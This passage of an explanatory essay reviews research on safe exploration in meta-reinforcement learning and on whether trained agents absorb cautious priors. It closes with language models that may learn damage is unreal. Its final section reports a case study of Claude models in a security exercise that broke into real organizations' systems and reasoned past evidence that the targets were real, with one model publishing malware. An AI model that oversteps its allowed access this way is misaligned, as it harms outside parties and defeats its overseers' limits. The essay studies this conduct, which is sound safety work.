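In the earlier examples, harm was a negative reward, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. A budget for harm prevents this. In the warning-sign example, with 1% of tasks dangerous, suppose a dangerous button now brings no coins and the budget allows an average of one harmful press per 500 tasks. Exactly one task in 500 has a dangerous button without a sign, so the best policy is to press every button without a sign and no button with one. This policy is still best if a safe button brings 1,000 coins instead of 1. When harm was a loss of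 99 coins and there was no budget, the same increase would have made the agent press every button.

Training usually enforces the budget with a penalty per unit of cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. The penalty rises while the agent is over the budget and falls while it is under. In the example with 1 coin per safe button, any penalty between about 12 and 445 coins gives the right policy. This method therefore still penalizes cost, but the designer chooses how much harm is acceptable and training finds the size of the penalty.

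The budget limits only the average harm, which depends on the mix of tasks. If 3% of buttons turn out to be dangerous, the same policy does three times the permitted harm.

### Cautious planning with a learned model

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, gave an early version of this two-phase approach. Their method, CARL, works as follows:

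1. Several networks learn to predict the results of actions in simulated environments that differ in some hidden way, such as the width of a car. Crashes are allowed here.
2. In the new environment, the agent uses these networks to simulate many possible plans. Each plan gets a range of predicted outcomes.
3. The agent picks a plan cautiously. One version averages only the worse half of the predicted rewards, much as CVaR focuses on the worst tasks. Another subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of a catastrophe.
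4. The agent takes the first action of the plan and then plans again. The networks keep training on what happens.

The researchers tested CARL on environments outside the training range. The table gives the hardest test of each kind for the version with the catastrophe penalty.

| Task | Training environments | Hardest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Lengths 0.4–0.8 | Length 2.5 | Failed on nearly every attempt, but held out longer than the baselines |
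| Driving around a corner | Car widths 0.05–0.10 | Width 0.20 | The only method to complete the turn |
| Running with a disabled joint | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Reward of about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the best baselines |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes 0.026–0.027 | Size 0.029 | Highest reward and fewest drops |

The baselines included the same kind of planner without caution and an agent trained against an adversary that disturbed its movements. That second agent did worse in the most unfamiliar environments even with 20 times as much training. Within the training range, the catastrophe penalty slightly reduced performance at balancing and driving. The version that averaged the worse half of rewards was less reliable, scoring only 750 on the running task and dropping the balls more often than the planner without caution.

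Zhang and colleagues also compared planning with and without the penalty, using identical network weights. The car slowed down and took a wide turn with the penalty, but clipped the corner without it. The networks had learned from the training tasks how much cars can vary, but the agent was careful because of the planning rule.

### Training with a budget

CARL keeps retraining its networks in the new environment. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a transformer that adapts through its memory alone. Their method, SCARED, repeats these steps:

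1. Draw a task and a random budget. Let the agent play 20 or 50 episodes of the task without clearing its memory, which records costs as well as rewards.
2. At every step, give the agent the part of the episode's budget that is left.
3. Train one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost.
4. Adjust the policy to increase reward. For episodes that went over budget, also adjust it to reduce cost, at the price $\lambda$.
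5. Raise $\lambda$ if the costliest episode exceeded the budget, and lower it if that episode stayed below.

The condition in step 4 stops the penalty from pushing costs down further in episodes that already meet the budget. Moeini and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about the problem, that if this process converges, it reaches an optimal policy within the budget, but they don't prove that it converges.

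In the simplest test, the agent moves around a grid of 81 squares with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. It sees only its own position and receives a penalty of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle. Two simulated robots, a point and a car, must solve a continuous version of this problem. Two others, a "half-cheetah" and an "ant", must run without exceeding a hidden speed limit.

In all five environments, the agent's reward rose and its costs fell from episode to episode, although its weights stayed fixed. It did better than all the baselines, which included two methods that retrain their weights on each new task. One of these, SafeMeta, earned good rewards on the running tasks but did not reduce its violations.

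The agent also explored more boldly and earned more reward in every environment when it had a larger budget. Its highest-cost episodes stayed close to the budget and almost always within it. This comparison changed only the budget and kept the same kind of test tasks, so the difference in caution can't have come from the prior.

Exploration here is safe only in a limited sense, because the agent can find an obstacle only by stepping on it. Almost a third of the squares hold one. If the obstacles were spread evenly, an agent with a budget of 1 would, on average, use it up after entering about three unknown squares in an episode. This is a reasonable way to learn when each mistake is minor, but if the obstacles were traps, the first one would end the run.

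### Checking each action against the budget

SCARED knows how much budget is left, but nothing prevents it from choosing an action that will probably overspend it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a filter, or shield. Four networks predict the cost that will follow each action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q^+$. If $B$ is the remaining budget, it multiplies the action's probability by

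$$e^{-\max(0,\;\hat Q^+ - B)}$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. With a budget of 3 left, an action with a predicted cost of 2 keeps its full weight, while one with a predicted cost of 5 keeps only 14%. For robots with a continuous range of movements, the shield samples eight actions from the policy and chooses among them.

| Environment | SCARED: reward | SCARED: cost | With shield: reward | With shield: cost |
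|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.62 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 1.34 | 324.4 | 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 252.8 | 1.84 | 154.3 | 0.35 |

The shield improved both reward and cost on the grid and for the ant. It made the half-cheetah much safer but much slower to earn reward. Some of the gains may not come from the shield's filtering, because its networks were trained together with the policy and shared some layers with it.

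In the two navigation tasks, the shielded agent initially had higher costs than SCARED. Its costs fell below SCARED's in the second episode for the car and the third for the point robot, and then averaged about 20–25% lower. This is a drawback in a safety filter, since an agent knows least about a new task at the beginning. The shielded agent also exceeded budgets close to zero, where even a small prediction error can cause a violation.

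Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step. The margin is the remaining budget minus the lowest predicted future cost among the available actions, and the bound depends on the networks' prediction errors. These errors were not negligible, since the cost predictions passed a related consistency check on only about 70–90% of steps in the test tasks. The researchers therefore do not claim a guarantee for the agent's behavior as a whole, and their filter can still choose an action predicted to exceed the budget. A stricter version, which ruled out such actions whenever possible, performed similarly in most environments but increased the half-cheetah's costs.

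The half-cheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next state, even though its test speeds came from the same range as its training speeds. The networks can therefore predict poorly even on a task from the training family.

### Imitating a careful learner

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate records of another algorithm learning a task, rather than to maximize reward, in the hope that it will pick up the process of learning and not just the final behavior. An early safe version used records from PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that penalizes safety violations. This version often failed, and on the running tasks it earned a negative reward in every episode.

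Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the records should show how to search cheaply and what to do when the budget runs low. They built a teacher that does both. On the grid, it tries an untested move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{B}{B_{\max}}$$

and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. With a full budget it always tries something new, and with a fifth of the maximum left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that caused a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest route it knows to be free of costs.

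The researchers recorded this teacher either with the maximum budget every time or with budgets drawn at random. On the grid, a transformer trained on the varied budgets earned more reward and exceeded its test budget 8.5 percentage points less often. In the navigation tasks, varied budgets nearly doubled the success rate, although the point robot's costs also rose. Varying the budgets comes closer than SCARED or the shield to instilling caution through the choice of training data. But the transformer copied caution that the researchers had written into the teacher, so the result doesn't show that experience of danger would produce caution.

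They also added a penalty that adjusts itself after deployment, in a method called A-Lag. Another part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the agent multiplies the action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat c}$. After each episode, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to how far the agent exceeded its budget, or falls if it stayed below. On the grid, an episode that costs 8 against a budget of 5 raises $\lambda$ by 0.2. This increase lowers an action's probability by about 18% relative to that of an action whose predicted cost is one unit lower.

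Each cell in this table shows the result for imitation alone, then for A-Lag. The reward is the average over the last three episodes.

| Environment | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 / 0.832 | 3.85 / 3.45 | 22.9% / 18.0% | 0.60 / 0.39 |
| Point robot | 0.173 / 0.164 | 10.04 / 9.69 | 13.9% / 13.7% | 4.20 / 3.88 |
| Car robot | 0.489 / 0.461 | 14.77 / 11.80 | 20.7% / 16.4% | 5.84 / 3.99 |
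| Half-cheetah | 206.7 / 218.5 | 3.70 / 3.59 | 12.3% / 15.8% | 2.46 / 1.99 |
| Ant | 350.9 / 286.4 | 5.55 / 4.08 | 35.6% / 18.4% | 2.17 / 2.23 |

Average cost fell in all five environments, but the average doesn't show how often or how far the agents went over budget. The half-cheetah went over budget more often even though its average cost fell. The ant went over about half as often, but by about 12 units each time instead of 6. Even with the adjustable penalty, between 14% and 18% of episodes went over budget.

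The evidence that $\lambda$ itself helps is also mixed. The same ant agent had an average cost of 3.54 with $\lambda$ held at zero and 4.08 with $\lambda$ allowed to rise. The ant's improvement over imitation alone therefore came from differences between training runs. When Kwon and colleagues varied the quality of the teacher's records, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 comparisons. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises only after an episode has gone over budget, it can't prevent the first violation.

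### A guarantee for tasks from the same family

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, prove that an agent can stay within its limit throughout learning. Their two main assumptions are that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that one policy exists that is safe in every possible task by some margin $\xi$.

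In training, their algorithm samples tasks until it has a small collection of representatives, such that almost any task from the distribution is close to one of them. It finds a nearly optimal policy for each representative and one policy that is safe for all of them. Learning a new task then proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with the safe policy.
2. Pick the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward.
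3. At the start of each run, use the candidate with a small probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise.
4. Compare the average reward and cost with the predictions for this mixture. If they differ too much, discard the candidate and go back to step 2.
5. If they agree for long enough, increase $\alpha$ and continue testing.

These experiments stay safe on average because the safe policy scores above the safety threshold. Suppose each step's safety score lies between −1 and 1, each step counts 10% less than the one before, and a policy is safe if its total is at least 0. If the safe policy has a total of 1, the algorithm starts with $\alpha$ at about 5%. Even a candidate with the worst possible total, −10, would leave the mixture's average above 0.

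With high probability, every mixture the algorithm tries is safe in this sense, but the guarantee is again about averages. In about one run in 20, the agent in this example uses an unproven candidate throughout, which would be unacceptable if a single run could cause a disaster.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed from the new task is

$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5},$$

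where $C$ is the number of representative tasks, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Halving the safety margin at least quadruples the number of samples. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems of this kind. The best comparable method without training tasks needs a number of samples that grows with $|S|^2|A|$ in place of $C$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. For a grid with 49 squares and four actions, that factor is 9,604, so training helps a lot if a few dozen representatives are enough.

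The researchers tested the algorithm on a grid of this size, where random noise sometimes pushes the agent off course into unsafe squares. The noise level varied between tasks, up to a maximum of 0.5. The shortest route to the goal is best at low noise, and a longer one along the edge is best at high noise. On ten new tasks, the algorithm and three baselines all stayed safe, but the algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best baseline. All the methods started from the same policy, which the researchers had found by solving the task with the maximum noise level.

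This starting policy is the clearest case so far of caution that comes from the training tasks. If the noisiest training task had been milder, the agent might have started with a riskier route. But that one task makes the agent cautious only because the training rule requires safety in every task. An agent trained for the best average over all tasks would have weighted the noisiest ones only by how often they occur, so gains in quieter tasks could have outweighed the danger in the noisy ones.

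### When the new task is outside the family

Assuming that some policy is safe in every possible world excludes the hardest problems, such as "Heaven or Hell", where no action is safe in all of them. The assumption holds for the button, because an agent can always leave it alone.

Ni and Kamgarpour leave changes in the task distribution to future work. If the noise in their grid rose to 0.6 after deployment, the starting policy could already be unsafe, and the theorem would not apply.

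Moeini and colleagues tested a change in the task distribution. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the center of the training grids and mostly near the edge of the test grids. In the random placement, a square four steps from the center had about one seventh of the center's weight during training and about seven times the center's weight during testing. They prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as these biases become infinitely strong. At the strength they used, however, every layout possible in testing was also possible in training. A Bayesian agent with the training distribution as its prior would therefore assign the test grids low probability but could still learn them.

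CARL had a harder test, since no training pole was longer than 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed on every attempt, and CARL's caution mostly delayed failure rather than preventing it.

None of these experiments introduced a new kind of danger. The budget-based agents also continued to receive costs in the new task, so in the real world something would have to recognize harm and report it to them. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs such a signal and does not remove the risk from hazards nobody has modeled. For example, damage that a robot's sensors don't register would not count against its budget.

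A designer can respond by broadening the training family, but Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis shows the drawbacks. If tasks vary evenly along several independent dimensions, the number of representatives needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten levels per dimension, six dimensions need a million representatives. A broader family is also less likely to have a policy that is safe in every task, and their algorithm needs such a policy to start safely.

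## Whether trained agents take up the prior they are given

Most of the safe-exploration methods did not rely on a prior to make the agent careful. A designer who uses training tasks to instill a cautious prior has to check that the trained agent has that prior. Seeing the agent refuse to press a button isn't enough, because an agent that had only learned a habit of refusing would do the same.

### Telling a prior from a habit

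A tester can distinguish a learned prior from a habit of refusing by showing the agent evidence of safety, because only the prior shifts as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose again that a safe button brings 1 coin and a dangerous one loses 99, so pressing breaks even at a 1% chance of danger. An agent trained with 5% dangerous tasks refuses a button whose label it can't see. In training, 90% of safe buttons and 10% of dangerous ones had a green label. If the tester uncovers a green label, the odds of danger fall ninefold and the probability drops from 5% to about 0.6%. An agent with the prior will then press the button, while one with the habit will still refuse.

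The size of the shift matters too. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a belief predicts from how many new observations it is worth. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 both give heads a 50% probability. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first person should move to 70% and the second only to 57%.

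One study described 64 coin tosses to nine language models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails, and then added new tosses. An ideal observer would give the earlier evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either format. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses as a record and 9 to 151 as a count, and the largest models did no better than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 tosses. A model can therefore give the right answer and still change it far too much or too little when it gets new evidence. Because the evidence in this study came from the prompt, the result doesn't show how firmly a model would hold a prior that came from training.

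A high score does not prove that an agent has taken up the prior it was given. Kuo and colleagues found that ordinary meta-trained agents could earn near-optimal reward even when their internal states matched the exact Bayesian beliefs poorly.

### A jammed key or a changed lock

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a small text game in which the prior, the evidence and the best decision are all known exactly. An agent has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest, and each obstacle comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest but fails at random 20% of the time. In a share $\nu$ of cases, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing".

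After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

Each time the key fails, the odds that the lock has changed go up fivefold. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability $\pi$ that this one has rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the key works with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the hammer is better once $\pi$ passes 44%. The best agent therefore tries the key twice, then switches to the hammer. It would switch after one failure if 30% of locks had changed, and after five if only 0.1% had.

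The researchers generated 9 million games using a scripted Bayesian player that tried the key first and then switched with probability $\pi(k)$. They trained small transformers from scratch on these games, showing each game only once. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. The researchers then measured how each model split its probability between the two tools, before and after reinforcement learning.

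| Probability of choosing the hammer | 5% of locks changed, one failure | 5% changed, two failures | 30% changed, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 21% | 57% | 68% |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 10% | 77% | 84% |
| Better choice with one try left | Key | Hammer | Hammer |

Before reinforcement learning, the models followed the posterior closely. For obstacle-tool pairs that appeared often in training, they differed from it by less than two percentage points on average. They also reproduced 95% of the difference the posterior predicts between reliable and unreliable pairs.

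This is good evidence that a network can learn the right numbers from its training data, but not quite that it applies Bayes' rule. The scripted player had already done the calculation, and the models only had to copy how often it switched. The key's failure rate was also the same in every game, so a model that had memorized one number for each pair and each count of failures would have passed the test.

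In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.67 million parameters had to work out a hidden one-to-one pairing of symbols from examples. On 2,000 pairings that had not appeared in training, the model's uncertainty differed from the exact value by only 0.003 bits on average. Memorizing could not explain this result, since even 20 symbols allow more than $10^{18}$ pairings. However, each example in this task rules out some pairings for certain, so the model never had to weigh an ambiguous failure.

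How often a pair appeared in training also mattered. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues included some pairs in 90,000 games and others in only 900. The models responded more weakly to each failure when they had rarely seen the pair, which made their behavior a little more like a habit. This works against caution, because a designer wants an agent to respond strongly to signs of a danger it has rarely met.

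### From graded bets to decisions

The researchers then trained the models with rewards. A model made a group of several attempts at the same problem and got a reward of 1 for each attempt in which it left the room within a move limit. Training made the actions in an attempt more likely if its reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

The models moved toward the better choice in each case in the table, even though most successful games use the key, which could have made the models stubborn. They became less likely to switch after one failure of a reliable key and more likely to switch after two. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

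The models' probabilities were no longer calibrated, though. A second failure now multiplied the odds of choosing the hammer by about 30, instead of five. But a Bayes-optimal agent takes the better action even if the margin is small, so a test of an agent trained on reward should check how much evidence the agent needs before it switches, and whether that amount changes correctly with the prior. The models did well on this test, favoring the hammer after one failure for the unreliable keys and after two for the reliable ones.

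The loss of calibration matters if the stakes change. If a blow from the hammer could destroy what was in the chest, the agent should wait until it was much more than 44% sure. An agent that has kept its probability estimate can compare it with the new threshold, but one that has learned only when to switch would have to relearn that. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), language models trained with right-or-wrong rewards tend to become less calibrated because the reward doesn't penalize guessing. The paper's remedy is to ask the model for its confidence and add to the reward a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A designer could similarly reward an agent for estimating danger accurately as well as for avoiding it.

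### When the right action is rare

In the earlier games, the scripted player often switched from the key to the hammer at the right moment. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next replaced this player in most of the games with one who kept trying the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to help. Depending on the mixture, the scripted players now chose the hammer in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of their decisions after two failures.

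When the share was 1 in 23, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs taught the model to switch. When it was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Those 90 runs made the models less likely to use the hammer, because the models kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer. Training cut the small probability they had originally given it by between a quarter and a half.

Of 210 runs, 53 taught the model to switch for all nine tested pairs and 138 for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one pair, yet its probability of switching for that pair rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails. That is encouraging for a designer who can't include every danger in training, although all of these obstacles worked the same way.

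Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The researchers could estimate the number of successful groups before training began:

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the chance that one attempt at problem $i$ switches in time and wins, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group and $r$ is how often the run repeats each problem. With about 10 expected successful groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35 the odds were even, and with 80 nine runs in ten learned.

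This explains why larger groups did worse on the same number of attempts. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 256 covers only 400 problems. If 5% of locks have changed, using the hammer can earn a reward on only about 20 of them, and just 1 of 10 runs succeeded. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs succeeded.

Some cases that had looked hopeless also succeeded with larger budgets. At 1 in 232, runs with four or eight times the usual budget succeeded 15 times out of 20, almost exactly as the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the usual budget for an even chance of success. Restarting was a poor use of the budget because it threw away partial progress. One long run succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but splitting the same budget into eight fresh starts produced at least one success in only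 3 of 10.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and this training method. With a lower learning rate, the models needed two to three times as many successful groups. Models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters needed about the same number, but all of these are tiny. Much larger models can also succeed suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that language models with 4 and 14 billion parameters made almost no progress on some programming tasks for a long time and then improved abruptly.

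### Rare dangers in finite training

Suppose an agent also needed 35 successful groups to learn a cautious action, and that 0.1% of groups contained a danger. The agent would then need at least 35,000 groups for an even chance of learning the action, assuming it tried the action at least once in every dangerous group. If it initially took the action in 1% of its attempts and each group had 16 attempts, only about 15% of the dangerous groups would include the action. The trainer would then need about 236,000 groups, or 3.8 million attempts, which is 37 times the standard budget in the key experiments.

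Making the disaster worse wouldn't necessarily help with this training method. If all 16 attempts press a dangerous button and lose the same amount, whether 99 coins or a million, each reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing. The loss affects training only when some attempts in the group avoid it. A trainer could compare each reward with a predicted reward instead of the group's average, so that an unexpected disaster would discourage pressing even if every attempt pressed the button. Demonstrations of the cautious action before reinforcement learning would also help, because they raise $q_i$.

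A training set may not include any dangerous tasks. If one task in 10,000 is dangerous and the trainer draws 10,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that all of them are safe. The agent's prior then depends on whether it treats those tasks as the only possible ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes an ideal predictor for each case. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the tasks in the training set, while the generalizing predictor's prior is the wider distribution they came from.

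A trained network can adopt the exact mix of its training tasks as its prior, or it can generalize beyond them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), a transformer learned to fit lines to data from examples in its input. With up to about 64 different training tasks, it behaved as if no other tasks existed and could not solve new ones. With many more, it moved toward generalizing, although memorizing the training tasks would have given it a slightly better training score. This suggests instilling caution with many different dangerous tasks rather than a few repeated ones. But once a network generalizes, its prior is no longer exactly the mix that the designer chose.

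The trainer can also generalize from the training tasks on the agent's behalf. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) estimates the underlying distribution from the available tasks and trains the agent on new tasks sampled from that estimate, which improved the agent's results on unseen tasks. This method could produce dangers intermediate between those in the training set, but it can't be expected to produce an entirely different kind of danger.

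### Oversampling danger changes the prior

Including more of a rare danger in training teaches the agent that the danger is common. Suppose that 5% of locks have actually changed and the trainer raises the share to 20%. Successful groups become about four times as common, but the best agent for the new mix switches to the hammer after the key fails once, when it estimates a 56% chance that the lock has changed. The actual chance is 21%. If this is the last try, the hammer opens the chest 21% of the time, while the key would have opened it 63% of the time. If the trainer raises the share to 50%, the best agent with only one try doesn't use the key.

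Repeating problems is safer if the trainer repeats all of them equally, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did, because the mix of problems stays the same. After 100 steps of training with each problem shown eight times, the chance of a winning switch had also risen 2.5-fold on separate test problems, so the training didn't lead to mere memorization.

A wrong prior matters less when tasks are long. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) notes that over a very long task, an agent should learn to act well if its prior gives the true world some small probability, but that little follows from this about short tasks. Even a long task wouldn't teach an agent what a button does if the agent never presses it.

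Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a way to practice on rare dangers without teaching that they are common. Their main example is a car on roads with invisible black ice. If a trainer keeps choosing icy roads because they are hard, the car may learn to drive slowly in all weather. Their method, SAMPLR, separates the situations the agent practices in from the outcomes it learns from:

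1. The trainer picks roads on which the agent has a lot to learn, even if such roads are rare in reality.
2. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed.
3. The second simulator redraws the hidden ice from the posterior, using the true frequency of ice as the prior and everything the car has experienced so far as evidence.
4. The agent learns from what its action leads to in the second simulator.

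Jiang and colleagues prove that if training finds the best policy, then in every situation the agent has practiced, that policy is Bayes-optimal for the true frequency of ice. They trained cars with ice on about 6% of the road on average and tested them on Formula 1 tracks. The table gives the average score over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Roads chosen at random | Hard roads, no correction | Hard roads, but ice left to chance | SAMPLR |
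|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in reality (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR did clearly better on very icy tracks and lost almost nothing in ordinary conditions. But the uncorrected method never showed the feared pessimism. It selected tracks by estimated regret, and the estimates were probably higher on tracks without ice because easy tracks offer higher rewards. The car got less practice on ice than random selection would have given it. A trainer who selects hard tasks automatically should therefore measure how much danger the agent meets, because the selection can distort the prior in either direction.

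SAMPLR needs a known frequency of danger and a simulator that can jump to any state. A designer who doesn't know the true frequency could deliberately use a cautious estimate. The procedure doesn't require the estimate to be accurate, so the designer could set how often the agent practices on danger separately from how common it should expect danger to be.

### Actions that training never covered

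Even with the right mix of tasks, an agent learns the consequences only of actions taken in training. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for agents that explore in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* They trained a network to predict the results of random actions in many environments, then froze it and used its predictions to reward a second network for collecting informative observations.

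Their theory assumes that the first network's predictions match the exact posterior. They warn that this can fail if the training distribution could not have produced the new environment, or if the second network chooses actions that the random behavior rarely tried. With four possible moves, for example, random behavior completes a particular sequence of ten moves about once in a million tries. An agent that pursues a reward is likely to seek out unusual situations, so it may rely most on the predictions that are least accurate.

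In experiments by Elmoznino and colleagues, this did little harm. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, agents did about as well with the trained network's predictions as with exact ones. But each answer in that game depends only on the current guess and the secret code. The researchers expect more trouble where actions change what can happen next, which is always the case with traps.

As a cautious agent learns to leave dangerous buttons alone, its training contains fewer and fewer examples of pressing them. The training score then no longer constrains what the agent would do after pressing one by accident, or whether it would recognize that a button had been made safe. In simulation, a trainer can fix this easily by starting some tasks just after a mistake and forcing some presses throughout training. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest training the predictor and the agent together, so that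 the predictor keeps learning from the situations the agent actually reaches, but they note that this might make training unstable.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to vary the share of dangerous tasks and compare the trained agents with the exact Bayes-optimal agent for each share. Several come close. Lange and Sprekeler compared trained agents with ideal ones across many settings, but their unknown option was a poor bet rather than a dangerous one. Kuo and colleagues included a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door, but they did not vary how common the danger was. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often the locks changed, but an agent that chose wrongly lost only a turn or, at worst, the game.

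Aryal and colleagues had the most suitable task, but they programmed the prior in directly and did not train an agent. In their task, the better of two slot machines carries a risk of losing 1,000 coins in some worlds. A researcher could use the same task for meta-training. Suppose an agent has 100 pulls, knows which machine is better, and abandons it after a first 1,000-coin loss. If the chance of that loss is 1% per pull in risky worlds, the agent should avoid the better machine when more than about 6% of worlds are risky. (For a single pull, the threshold was 4%.) An agent trained with 2% risky worlds should therefore play the better machine, and one trained with 12% should avoid it.

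If the agents trained with 12% still chose the risky machine, the researcher could train them for longer to see whether they had encountered too few disasters. The researcher could then change the chance of disaster per pull and tell the agents about it through an input they had learned to use in training. An agent that had learned a prior rather than a habit would change its choice when the new chance crossed the threshold.

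## What language models learn about the consequences of their actions

Nobody chooses the share of risky worlds for a large language model the way a researcher would in the slot-machine experiment. Its developer trains it to predict an enormous body of text, then trains it with rewards in many practice environments, such as coding projects and mock websites. The text and environments together form a task distribution, but nobody has fully specified it or counted how often a destructive action leads to a lasting loss. If the model has a prior about consequences, researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

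A language model can learn from pretraining text what happens to a company that loses its customer records, but only reinforcement learning determines whether losing them affects the model's own score. In many training environments, the records are fake and a reset restores them before the next attempt.

### The hypothesis

A model trained mostly where damage is simulated and reset may come to expect that damage isn't real. This is still a hypothesis, but the frequency of rewards shows how it could happen. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. In a sandbox, a practice environment closed off from the outside world, an automated scorer may check only whether the model completed the task. Completing it then earns the reward every time, whatever the model breaks along the way.

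Suppose 90% of episodes take place in such sandboxes. In the other 10%, the damage counts, and the model earns the reward only by stopping. If the model gets a task it can finish only by destroying somebody's data, and it can't tell which kind of episode it is in, finishing earns the reward nine times as often as stopping. Stopping becomes the better choice only if the model sees evidence more than nine times as likely where damage counts as in a sandbox. Developers try to make sandboxes realistic, which weakens such evidence. For example, if a valid security certificate appears on every real system and in half of the sandboxes, seeing one only doubles the odds that the damage counts.

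In one version of the hypothesis, the model gives weight to harm but wrongly believes that none is happening. In the other, it gives harm no weight because harm never changed its score. A tester could tell these apart by convincing the model that a system is real, which would stop a model with the false belief but not one indifferent to harm.

### Four break-ins

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks mostly to this error. It later concluded that the models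 had also interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model usually described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, while the original had clearly done so for about 1%. Some of this gap is reasonable because the original's instructions ruled out internet access and the fresh copies had no such instructions.

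The change in its answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and to near zero by the time it published the software. Evidence that the internet was real was accumulating, so by Bayes' rule the model should have acknowledged the possibility more often as it went on.

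Anthropic then replayed the moment before the model committed itself, with stronger signs of reality edited in. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model gave harm some weight, though perhaps not much. When the researchers inserted a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of these replays it went looking for a simulated alternative. In one exchange, it put the chance of a real target at 5% and carried on. By the threshold rule for the button, this is the best choice only if the harm counts for less than 19 times the value of finishing.

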